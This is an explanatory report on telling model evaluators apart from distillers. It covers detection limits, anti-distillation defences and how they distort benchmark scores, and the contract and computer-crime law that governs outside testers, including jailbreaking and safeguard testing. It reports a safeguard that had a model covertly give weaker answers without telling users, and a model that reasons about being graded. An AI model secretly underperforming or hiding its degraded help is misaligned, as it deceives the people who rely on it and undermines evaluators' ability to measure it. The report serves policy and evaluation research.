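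The false-alarm rates are based on few weeks. Hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 24 weeks during development, but by the rule of three, that excludes only rates above about 3/24, or 12%. In the 17 untouched weeks, the rate of nearly 2% comes from false alarms in only two or three weeks.

The campaigns also made up a far larger share of the traffic than they would at a large provider. The 50 copying accounts were 14% to 50% of the accounts in each group the monitor examined, but they would be only 0.05% of the 100,000 accounts a large provider might have. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught many campaigns. Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

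WildChat contains consumer conversations rather than traffic from companies' programs, so its false-alarm rates are probably lower than a provider's would be. People chatting with a free assistant rarely run a benchmark from ten accounts, but business customers do so whenever they choose a model. The 1.8% in the table is for weeks without added benchmark runs. If one week in five contained a ten-account mathematics benchmark and the two-scale test flagged 87% of those, the benchmarks alone would cause false alarms in 17% of weeks.

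### What a copier has gained by the time of the alarm

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the copier has learned much. Khilar measured how much a copier would learn by training small models on each campaign's prompts and answers, then testing them on 400 GSM8K problems. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs rather than a live model.

One of these students, SmolLM2-360M, solved only 3.5% of the problems at the start. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. Each extra point took more queries than the last, but the model was still improving at 10,000.

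Qwen2.5-0.5B started at about 34% and gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, but nothing more from 900. Khilar's explanation is that Qwen already had the skill and needed a few examples to learn the expected form of answer, much as Muennighoff and colleagues suggested for their larger Qwen model.

When a plain campaign sent 1,640 queries a week, all three detectors typically raised their first alarm in the first week. By then SmolLM2 had gained 8.8 points, over half of what it gained from 10,000 queries. Qwen would have collected its 100 useful answers on the first day. A monitor that checks traffic in weekly batches can stop a long campaign, but it is too slow to protect a skill that the copier's model nearly has.

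The provider can get stronger evidence by waiting. A weekly false-alarm rate of 1.8% gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks, which is roughly what Khilar observed. Under a stricter rule that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, the two-scale test did not raise an alarm until the third week, and by then SmolLM2 had gained 12.7 points.

Some campaigns escaped every detector. The most successful raised SmolLM2's score by 4.4 points with 3,000 queries, 42% of the gain from a plain campaign of the same size. This result comes from one very small student model and one subject, and 4.4 points is only about 18 problems out of 400. A company with a strong base model of its own may be in Qwen's position more often than SmolLM2's.

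### A limit on any detector that sees only queries

Khilar briefly proves a limit on every detector of this kind, building on an older argument about hidden messages. A better monitor therefore could not fix the trouble with evaluators.

Suppose that an innocent group whose queries look exactly like a campaign's appears in a given week with probability p. A detector catches a share D of campaigns. Since it sees the same thing in both cases, it must also raise an alarm in a share D of the weeks with the innocent group. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of p × D. If the provider will accept a total false-alarm rate of at most a, then p × D can't exceed a, so

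D ≤ a / p

With a = 1% and p = 20%, the detector can catch at most 5% of campaigns. Over 1,000 weeks, 200 would contain an innocent group of this kind, and a detector that flags 5% of them raises 10 false alarms, which is the entire 1% allowance. If such groups appeared in 80% of weeks, the detector could catch at most 1.25% of campaigns. The limit disappears only if these groups appear no more often than the false alarms the provider will accept.

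A better encoder or a faster computer makes no difference, because the proof doesn't depend on how the detector works. It does depend on two assumptions. The innocent group's queries must follow exactly the same pattern as the campaign's, and they must be unrelated to the rest of that week's traffic. Real testers and real copiers might differ in some small way that a detector could learn, and small differences add up over time. If each week provides an average amount of evidence E, the number of weeks that the best possible test needs is about

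ln(1/a) / E

where E is a standard measure of how different the two patterns are, called relative entropy. With a = 1%, an E of 1 means about five weeks of watching, and an E of 0.1 means 46. A distiller who needs 1,000 answers would have finished long before that.

Khilar's detectors used only the subject matter of the queries. Writing style and request timing remain untested, and either might separate evaluators from distillers better. But an evaluator's script and a distiller's script could easily have the same timing, since both send a long list of questions as fast as the rate limit allows.

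### Who is behind an alarm

Even a detector that catches nearly every distiller can flag mostly non-distillers, because distillers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider watches 1,000 groups of accounts, of which 10 are distillers, 50 are evaluation pipelines (programs that run tests on models) and 940 are other customers. Its monitor flags 90% of distillers, 80% of evaluation pipelines and 1% of the rest.

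| Group | Number | Share flagged | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 10 | 90% | 9 | about 15% |
| Evaluation pipelines | 50 | 80% | 40 | about 68% |
| Other customers | 940 | 1% | 9.4 | about 16% |

About 58 groups trigger alarms, and only 9 of them are distillers. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged group, it would stop 9 of the 10 distillers but also 40 of the 50 evaluators.

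Catching more distillers or flagging fewer ordinary customers would barely raise the share of alarms caused by distillers. That share would be only 17% if the monitor caught all 10 distillers, or 18% if it instead never flagged any of the 940 other customers. But if the provider already knew 40 of the 50 evaluators and excluded them from monitoring, the alarms would fall to about 26, and distillers would cause 34% of them.

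Khilar also reports a much higher figure, but it measures how accurately the monitor picks out accounts once a campaign is present, not how likely an alarm is to mean a campaign. When the two-scale test caught a campaign in the development weeks, between 94% and 100% of the accounts it pointed to belonged to the campaign. This figure covers only weeks that contained a campaign and had no added test runs.

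### What identity and payment records add

The proof applies to detectors that use only queries, so the provider can avoid this limit by using other information, such as names, payment cards, internet addresses and company registrations. These can differ between two groups that send exactly the same questions.

These records work well alongside the queries. When the two-scale test caught a campaign, its short list contained only 12 to 31% of the accounts involved. An investigator can then look for other accounts that used the same card. An investigator can also start from the records and use the queries to find more accounts. Khilar assumed that payment and address records had already exposed 30% of a campaign (15 of 50 accounts), then searched for the accounts whose queries were most closely related to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000 accounts.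 The real figure would probably be lower, because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and gave the program the campaign's size.

However, a link between accounts doesn't show what they are used for, so the records are more useful when they identify someone the provider can check. A university group with a public website and a named lead researcher is easier to trust than forty accounts with unrelated names that share one payment card. But a small evaluator without an institution behind it may look more like the forty accounts, and a distiller can set up a company that looks respectable.

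Khilar also simulated an experiment in which a provider slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, the provider can calculate how often such a pattern would appear by chance, whatever else is happening in the traffic. The test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts the monitor hadn't flagged. It also raised an alarm for 82 to 98% of innocent teams that shared a queue of work between accounts, which companies do to keep a service running. The test would take about three months and would slow the service for every honest customer in the flagged group.

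Khilar recommends that providers review alarms by hand before acting on them. A reviewer can compare the flagged queries with published test sets, although distillers could use those questions too, and careful evaluators keep some of theirs private so that no model trains on them. A reviewer can also ask the customer what the queries are for. The invoice firm could explain its ten accounts in one email and show its table of results. If the provider had suspended the accounts automatically, the firm would have lost its test halfway through, and an evaluator on day 50 of a 60-day test would have lost far more work.

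Review takes staff time and reduces customers' privacy, because somebody reads their queries. If the proportions in the example held for 100,000 groups, staff would have more than 5,800 alarms to review, about 4,000 of them caused by people testing the model.

<!-- Note for the editor: Karchmer (2023) is left out. The researcher's tool refused that work as not to be used and not to be looked for elsewhere, so the account of provable limits rests on Khilar's bound alone. -->

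## What happens to measurements when a provider alters its answers?

A provider that can't tell evaluators from distillers can alter the answers it gives everyone to make them less useful for training a rival model. Depending on the method, this can leave an evaluator's test score unchanged, lower it, or make it look more precise than it is.

### Leaving out the probabilities

Some APIs have reported the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which Carlini and colleagues used to recover part of a model. A provider can stop reporting these probabilities without affecting ordinary test scores, which depend only on whether the text of each answer is right.

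It does make rare behaviour much more expensive to measure, because a tester who sees only text has to repeat each query many times. To estimate a probability p with a standard error of a fraction r of its value, she needs

n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

answers. If p is 1% and she wants a standard error of a tenth of that, n is 9,900.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) mentions two harsher defences from earlier work on models that sort inputs into categories. One distorts the reported probabilities to interfere with a copier's training. The other returns wrong answers to inputs unlike those the model normally receives. A tester who sends unusual inputs to see how the model handles them would then record the defence's wrong answers as the model's mistakes.

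### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It charged customers for the reasoning but showed them only a summary. The programmer Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. This required letting the model express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users reasoning that might violate them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Competitive advantage is relevant to distillation because reasoning is good training material, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed with Gemini's.

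Leading providers still commonly hide their models' reasoning. ARC Prize couldn't see GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning in September 2026, and Google says it protected Gemini's reasoning from a campaign to extract it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API never returns either model's raw reasoning. Customers get an empty field by default but can ask for a summary.

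A provider can hide a model's reasoning without changing scores based on final answers, as long as the test program sends the hidden reasoning back with each new request where the API allows it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the test program discarded its reasoning after every move.

Anthropic also refuses requests to write the reasoning into the answer, which is a bigger problem for testers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists prompts that commonly cause these refusals, including ones that ask for a scratchpad section before the answer or a "reasoning" field in structured output. Test prompts written for older models may well ask for these, because written working often raises those models' scores. If the test program counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the model loses points on questions it could have solved. Customers can still ask for a short explanation of an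 answer.

The tester also loses evidence about why the model got its score. A correct answer may come from working through the problem or from having seen it in training, and the reasoning sometimes shows which. It may also show that the model had identified the prompt as a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 reasons about being graded at significant rates, though not always in words. Anthropic's staff could find this out by studying the reasoning and the model's internal states, but an outsider has at best a summary of the reasoning.

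### Sending some questions to another model

With fallback, software called a classifier checks each request for certain subjects, and a different model answers the ones it flags. OpenAI used fallback with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned that legitimate work could also be rerouted. It also said it was checking whole accounts and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. With account-level checks, a few flagged questions early in a test could change which model answers the later ones.

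Anthropic uses fallback for more subjects. The table combines OpenAI's page with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and the equivalent page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Model requested | Flagged subject | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
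| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry with possible harmful uses | Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses; building leading AI models | Claude Opus 5 |

In Anthropic's apps, the switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off. Its API refuses a flagged request unless the customer has turned on fallback. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so a harmless question about a flagged document can trigger them.

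Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model would score 80% on any part of it. The classifier flags 20 of them, and the weaker model that answers those scores 50%. The measured score is

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74

If the tester counts refusals as failures instead, the score is 64%. If she leaves out the flagged questions, it is 80%, but only because the flagged questions in this example are as hard as the rest. A model that would get 60% of the flagged questions and 85% of the others right would also score 80% overall. Leaving out the flagged questions would raise its score to 85%.

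Anthropic reports scores for two models with the same weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable has extra safeguards, which hand the rest of any flagged attempt to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that each model attempted five times, Mythos scored 88%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 82.7%. Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. Mixing the Mythos and Opus averages in that proportion gives 86.9%, 2.6 points more than Fable scored. Switching models partway through an attempt may have lowered the score, and the flagged tasks may have been ones where Opus is weak. The gap could also be due to chance, because its standard error is about 2.1 points if the attempts are independent. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%.

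### How benchmark publishers report fallback

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable before its launch, included the fallback answers in its score. It recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but hard science questions aren't typical of an average session. The leaderboard entry, *Claude Fable 5*, carries the label "Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback", so readers can see that the score includes answers from two models.

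Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable from second place to 94th. Opus correctly answered about 38% of the whole test, so Fable must have refused at least that share. If it refused 40%, it got about 93% of the remaining questions right. The lower score shows how often a user would get a correct answer without Opus as a fallback, but it is a very poor measure of the model's knowledge of science.

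Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable completed without Opus taking over. Fable passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On all the tasks, including those that Opus took over, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The first comparison keeps Opus's work out of Fable's score, but it covers only subjects that did not trigger the classifiers.

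### Testing the product or testing the model

Testing the product as sold measures what customers get, including safeguards and fallback, while testing with the safeguards off measures what the underlying model can do. The invoice firm needs the first. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs both, because the second shows what would happen if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

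What the public can do with a product and what its model can do may differ greatly in the subjects that worry evaluators most. Anthropic reports that Mythos scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits, but that Fable does about as well as Opus on cybersecurity because classifiers detect the subject and hand the work to Opus. An outsider who tests Fable's hacking skills is therefore mostly testing Opus. The result may be a fair estimate of what the public can do with the product while its safeguards hold, but it is a false negative for the model's ability. That ability still matters because the cybersecurity safeguards could be broken, which Anthropic calls "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

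Anthropic's system card labels each result as Mythos or Fable, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and offers Mythos only to vetted partners. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. For outsiders, this is close to true in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly every question. The conclusion is too strong for subjects such as ordinary programming, where fallback is rarer.

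A product score should also include the test date. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, so the same test could give different results in July and September even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

### Giving separate accounts the same random numbers

Diao and colleagues' own method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), changes neither the model nor the chance of any particular answer. A model's answer depends on the question and on a series of random numbers that settle which of the likely tokens comes next. Each request normally gets fresh random numbers. LADS chooses them in three steps:

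1. The provider sorts the query into one of many groups by meaning.
2. It counts how many queries in that group the account has sent so far.
3. It uses the group, the count and a secret key to calculate a seed, the starting point for the random numbers.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers vary as much as they would without LADS. But the third question that one account asks about percentages has the same seed as the third that any other account asks about them. If the two questions are identical, both accounts receive the same answer, word for word.

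A distiller with 50 accounts may want 50 different solutions to a problem, because variety helps a student model handle new problems, but under LADS all 50 accounts could receive the same solution. In the simplest version, where there are no separate queries to consider, K accounts that each collect T answers get only T different answers in total. The usual bound on the gap between a student's performance in training and on new material then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 100 accounts the bound is ten times looser. In the full version, the bound depends on N, the number of groups that the queries fall into. LADS helps most when N is much smaller than K, as when a distiller has many accounts and a narrow subject.

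The team tested LADS by collecting answers from a large Qwen model and using them to train smaller "student" models. They made ten wordings of each prompt. To imitate imperfect sorting, prompts in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 43.6% to 73.4% after training on ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% after training on LADS answers. Across five combinations of student and test, LADS removed 19% to 44% of the gain. The students still learned a lot, so this version of LADS would make copying less efficient but wouldn't stop it.

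Diao and colleagues say LADS might mainly harm large academic evaluators, because some of them query a model from many accounts with equivalent prompts. They say providers who use LADS should offer such evaluators separate access without the shared random numbers.

The harm to a test is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose a team uses ten accounts to collect 100 answers each, and half of the answers are right. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error is

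√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

But if all ten accounts return the same 100 answers, the team really has 100 answers, and the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

The team would report a 95% range of about 3 points either side of its score when the true range is about 10. In less extreme cases, the number of independent answers that the data are worth is

n / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

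where n is the total number of answers, K is the number of accounts and ρ is the correlation between matching answers from different accounts. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 1,000 answers are worth about 526, and the standard error is 2.2 points.

The effect on a search for rare failures is just as large. If ten accounts each return the same 3,000 safe answers, an evaluator can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent answers would allow.

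LADS doesn't raise or lower the score on average, and an evaluator who uses one account loses nothing. But with a low rate limit, one account may take months to finish the test.

### Changing the words themselves

Savani and colleagues' *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) takes a different approach and changes the model's choice of tokens, so that its written reasoning becomes poor training material. The provider keeps a small model to stand in for the distiller's student. For each possible next token y, it estimates Δ(y), how fast the student's errors on some task would grow if training made it favour that token. It then picks the token with a probability proportional to

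exp( log p(y) / τ + λ Δ(y) )

where p(y) is the token's original probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. When λ is 0, this is ordinary sampling.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B a probability of 40%, with τ = 1. If Δ is 0 for A and 1 for B, setting λ to 0.5 multiplies B's weight by about 1.65. This raises B's probability to 52%, making it more likely than A.

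As λ rises, the model's own answers get worse, though the student trained on them gets worse faster, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). An evaluator would therefore measure the model as weakened by whatever λ the provider had chosen. Unlike the loss of precision under LADS, this error is systematic, like the one in Jo and Wilson's equation, so asking more questions won't remove it. A test of final answers can also miss some of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should be checked for fluent, usable reasoning as well as accuracy.

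Another method rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), student models trained on the rewritten reasoning scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, which is close to random guessing.

These two methods matter mainly for providers that still show their models' reasoning.

### Which changes a tester would notice

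A tester can see at once that an API doesn't return probabilities or reasoning. Fallback is also easy to find if the tester checks the records. Anthropic's API names the model that answered, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records the name for each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

A careless tester could still miss the switch. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded Fable's fallbacks in a separate log, so evaluators had to search that log to find out which tasks Opus had worked on. In the API, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those replies name the model but lack the usual marker of a switch. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the API logs showed the switch, but OpenAI was still adding notices to its other products. The forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan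 to add them, which suggests that some users lost the stronger model before they could see a notice.

A team using one account would not be able to detect LADS, but a team that compared accounts might notice long answers that matched word for word. Antidistillation sampling might produce odd wording at high strength, but some researchers are working to make such changes harder to spot. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) considers detectability in its design and alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning.

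Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable to build rival models was also meant to be invisible. When Fable launched on 9 June 2026, the system card said that the model would give less effective help with such requests and wouldn't tell the user. According to the original text, quoted by the blogger TheZvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included changing the prompt and applying steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. After many AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with visible fallback, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

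Anthropic explained why it had hidden the changes in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, far too little to matter in a general test. But a benchmark on training large AI models could consist almost entirely of affected requests. Early prototypes of the safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a lack of ability. A model-identity audit would have helped little, since the same model was still answering. A tester who had read the system card would have known that some answers might be weaker, but not which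 ones, so she couldn't have excluded them or scored them separately.

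## What do contracts and the law allow an outside tester to do?

An outside tester can normally send a model as many ordinary questions as her account allows and publish the model's score. She may break her contract with the provider if she automates a chat app, uses several accounts to get around a limit, or tries to defeat a safeguard. The provider can then close her account. In the United States, breaking the contract is probably not a crime by itself, but it is unsettled how computer-crime law applies to some common ways of testing a model.

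### What the terms forbid

The contract that applies depends on how the tester reaches the model. Someone who types questions into ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while a firm that sends them through the API accepts OpenAI's Services Agreement, dated May 2025. Anthropic also has separate terms for its apps and its API, plus a Usage Policy that applies to everyone.

OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users from extracting answers "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of 62 services that offer free access through a website or app and found that 57 restrict automated access.

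This is a problem for a reporter who wants to ask ChatGPT the same 500 questions every week. She can type them in by hand or send them through the API with a script. But the app may have its own standing instructions and filters, so the API results may not match what ordinary users see.

Both OpenAI contracts forbid circumventing rate limits, and the API contract also forbids setting up the service to avoid usage limits. If the invoice firm had its ten employees open accounts because one account would have taken too long, it probably broke this rule. If they already had accounts for their own work and split the test for convenience, it is less clear whether the firm broke the rule. Of the 62 services that Hou and colleagues examined, 49 restrict getting around limits, and 35 restrict using several accounts or claiming a free allowance repeatedly.

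Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a narrower rule on multiple accounts. It covers malicious coordination and creating accounts to avoid detection, get round guardrails or send similar inputs that would break the policy anyway. School mathematics questions don't break the policy, so the firm would probably comply with this rule. The revised policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

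OpenAI also bars its API customers from buying, selling or transferring keys. A researcher who lends her key to a colleague at another university could break this rule without either of them considering it abuse.

### Reverse engineering and training

OpenAI's API contract forbids reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and any other attempt to discover the service's underlying components. Carlini and colleagues' measurement of a model's width would fall under this definition, but they had OpenAI's permission. A test of whether a model can do arithmetic doesn't try to discover any component, so the clause shouldn't apply to it. Recovering memorised training text, as Nasr and colleagues did, is closer to being prohibited because the contract also forbids extracting data except as the service permits.

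Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid attempts to extract or replicate its models or their underlying data. The French company Mistral forbids attempts to discover the algorithms, weights or systems behind its products, according to an extract of its terms published by ConductAtlas.

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering doesn't apply where the law overrides it, which may matter in Europe. A 2009 EU directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and contract terms can't take this right away. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a company that had studied a rival's software to write a program with the same functions. But an API customer never receives a copy of the model, so it's unclear whether she has the same right.

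The clauses on training vary more. OpenAI forbids using answers to develop models that compete with its own, and Google has a similar rule. According to ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service" without approval, but don't define "competing". Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, a contract for schools, contain the same clause.

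Read literally, these clauses could cover a rival laboratory that compares Claude with its own model and then works on the subjects where its model did worse. The laboratory never trains on Claude's answers, but it uses them to decide what to improve.

Evaluators sometimes train a small model to grade answers automatically. OpenAI lets API customers use its models' answers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models or sell access to them. An evaluator who publishes her grader so that others can check her work is no longer covered by this permission, though she breaks the contract only if the grader competes with an OpenAI product. Anthropic's Usage Policy is stricter and requires permission before anyone trains any AI model on Claude's answers.

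### Testing the safeguards

The terms restrict safeguard testing more than any other kind of testing. OpenAI forbids bypassing any "protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) without prior authorisation. Its examples of jailbreaking include instructing the model to produce harmful output, which an evaluator has to try in order to find out whether a safeguard works.

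Anthropic states that running into a block isn't a violation by itself, which protects a tester whose chemistry questions set off a classifier by accident. The policy also allows security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test. Claude belongs to Anthropic, so this doesn't let an outsider attack Claude's safeguards without permission.

The table shows how these rules apply to some ordinary evaluation practices.

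| Practice | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run a public test set through the API within its limits | Normally allowed | Normally allowed |
| Run it through the chat app with a script | Forbidden | Forbidden without explicit permission |
| Split it over several API accounts to avoid a limit | Forbidden | Less clear if the questions are harmless |
| Try to get past a safeguard | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorisation |
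| Measure a hidden part of the model | Forbidden | Probably forbidden as reverse engineering |
| Train a private grader on the answers | Allowed through the API if it mainly classifies data | Needs authorisation |

Some terms also make it harder for an evaluator to keep her questions private. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review everything a customer sends to them, even if the customer had an agreement that her data would not be stored. The evaluator can then no longer be sure that nobody outside her team has read her questions, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic trains on them.

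### Publishing the results

Database companies have long used contracts to stop customers from publishing test results. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its licence so that customers needed permission to publish benchmark results. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses.

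Researchers responded by hiding the names of the products they tested. Many database papers compare the researchers' own system with "System X" or "DBMS-A", which is little help to a reader choosing a product. Some companies have since loosened their restrictions. Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021 after arguing publicly with its competitor Snowflake about whose product was faster.

OpenAI's two contracts contain no DeWitt clause. Both give users ownership of the answers they receive but require them to follow a separate policy on sharing and publication. The API contract also forbids either side from making public statements about their business relationship without permission. A report on GPT-6 Astra's test scores isn't such a statement, but a line thanking OpenAI for its support as a supplier might be.

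Anthropic's consumer terms contain something closer to a DeWitt clause. They forbid any use of Claude that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company to harm of any kind, "including reputational harms". An accurate report that Claude gives dangerous medical advice would harm Anthropic's reputation. The clause looks like a catch-all rather than a deliberate ban on criticism, but a tester can't know in advance how Anthropic would apply it.

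US law limits clauses of this kind. In 2003 a New York court barred the software company Network Associates from using a clause that restricted reviews and benchmark results, because its wording misled customers about their rights. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, including assessments of how well a product performs. The Act doesn't give companies or universities this protection, and it may not stop a provider from closing the account of someone who published a bad review.

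Other researchers need full transcripts to check a result, but 10,000 good published answers can also serve as training data. Anthropic's commercial clause forbids supporting anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. The clause doesn't mention intent, so it could apply to an evaluator who posts transcripts for scientific reasons and doesn't mean to help a distiller.

### What a provider can do about a breach

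The provider's quickest remedy is to close the account. OpenAI can suspend an individual user if it determines that she broke the terms or that her use could cause risk or harm to anyone. She can appeal to its support team. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify API customers before suspending them, but it can act without notice when necessary. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user on suspicion alone. In its contract for schools, Anthropic accepts no liability for data lost through a suspension.

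If a provider had to prove a breach before suspending access, it would often act too late to stop copying. But a suspension in the middle of a long test can ruin the test, even if the tester later wins an appeal.

A provider could also claim damages. Under OpenAI's API contract, neither side is normally liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, but this protection doesn't apply if the customer breaks the rules on use described above. Total liability usually can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A university group that spent $2,000 in that time and accidentally broke a limit would owe at most $2,000. The cap doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that deliberately jailbreaking a model is wilful misconduct.

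Most disputes under OpenAI's terms go to private arbitration, although OpenAI can still ask a court to order someone to stop. So few disputes about these clauses are likely to produce a public ruling that other testers could rely on.

A contract also binds only the people who accept it. If an evaluator publishes her transcripts and someone else trains a model on them, that person may never have agreed to the provider's terms. Copyright doesn't help the provider much either, because US copyright law protects only work with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). These gaps may help explain why Anthropic asked Congress in June for penalties against laboratories that distil its models.

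### Breaking a contract and breaking a computer-crime law

A breach of contract is a private matter between the tester and the provider, but a tester who commits a computer crime can go to prison. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets the injured party sue if the losses are large enough. If breaking the terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access, a company could make more conduct criminal by changing its terms.

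The same activity can have different results under the two kinds of law, as it did for hiQ Labs, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that collecting pages open to everyone probably didn't violate the Act. That November, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in exchange for about $5,000. He ran the search with his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

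The Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits to him, and described the question as whether the gates are "up or down". Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his improper motive didn't matter under this law.

A tester with a valid API key is in a similar position to Van Buren. She is allowed to use the model, even if she asks questions for a purpose the provider forbids. The same reasoning protects a distiller who opened his account honestly, since he also gets only the answers any customer could get. It doesn't protect someone who uses stolen keys, because nobody gave him access.

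In a footnote, the court left open whether the gate must be a technical barrier or can be a contract term. The question matters a great deal to testers because providers could try to use their terms as a gate.

A trial court in Washington considered this question a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The remaining plaintiffs, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fake employer and job-seeker profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. Because they feared prosecution, they asked the court to rule that applying the Act to their study would violate their freedom of speech.

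The judge held that breaking a public website's terms in this way isn't a crime under the Act, so he dismissed the researchers' case as moot without deciding the free-speech question. The ruling is encouraging for people who audit AI systems, but other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned sites that anyone could join, and a judge might treat a model differently if the provider checks each user's identity before giving access.

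### What the two cases leave open for AI testing

Neither case involved a language model, and the idea of a gate doesn't fit one very well. A jailbreak uses the same text box as any other question and doesn't open a restricted folder. A provider could still argue that a safety classifier is a technical barrier, and that someone who tricks it obtains off-limits information. This argument seems stronger for hidden instructions or memorised personal details, which existed before the question, than for a new answer the model composes.

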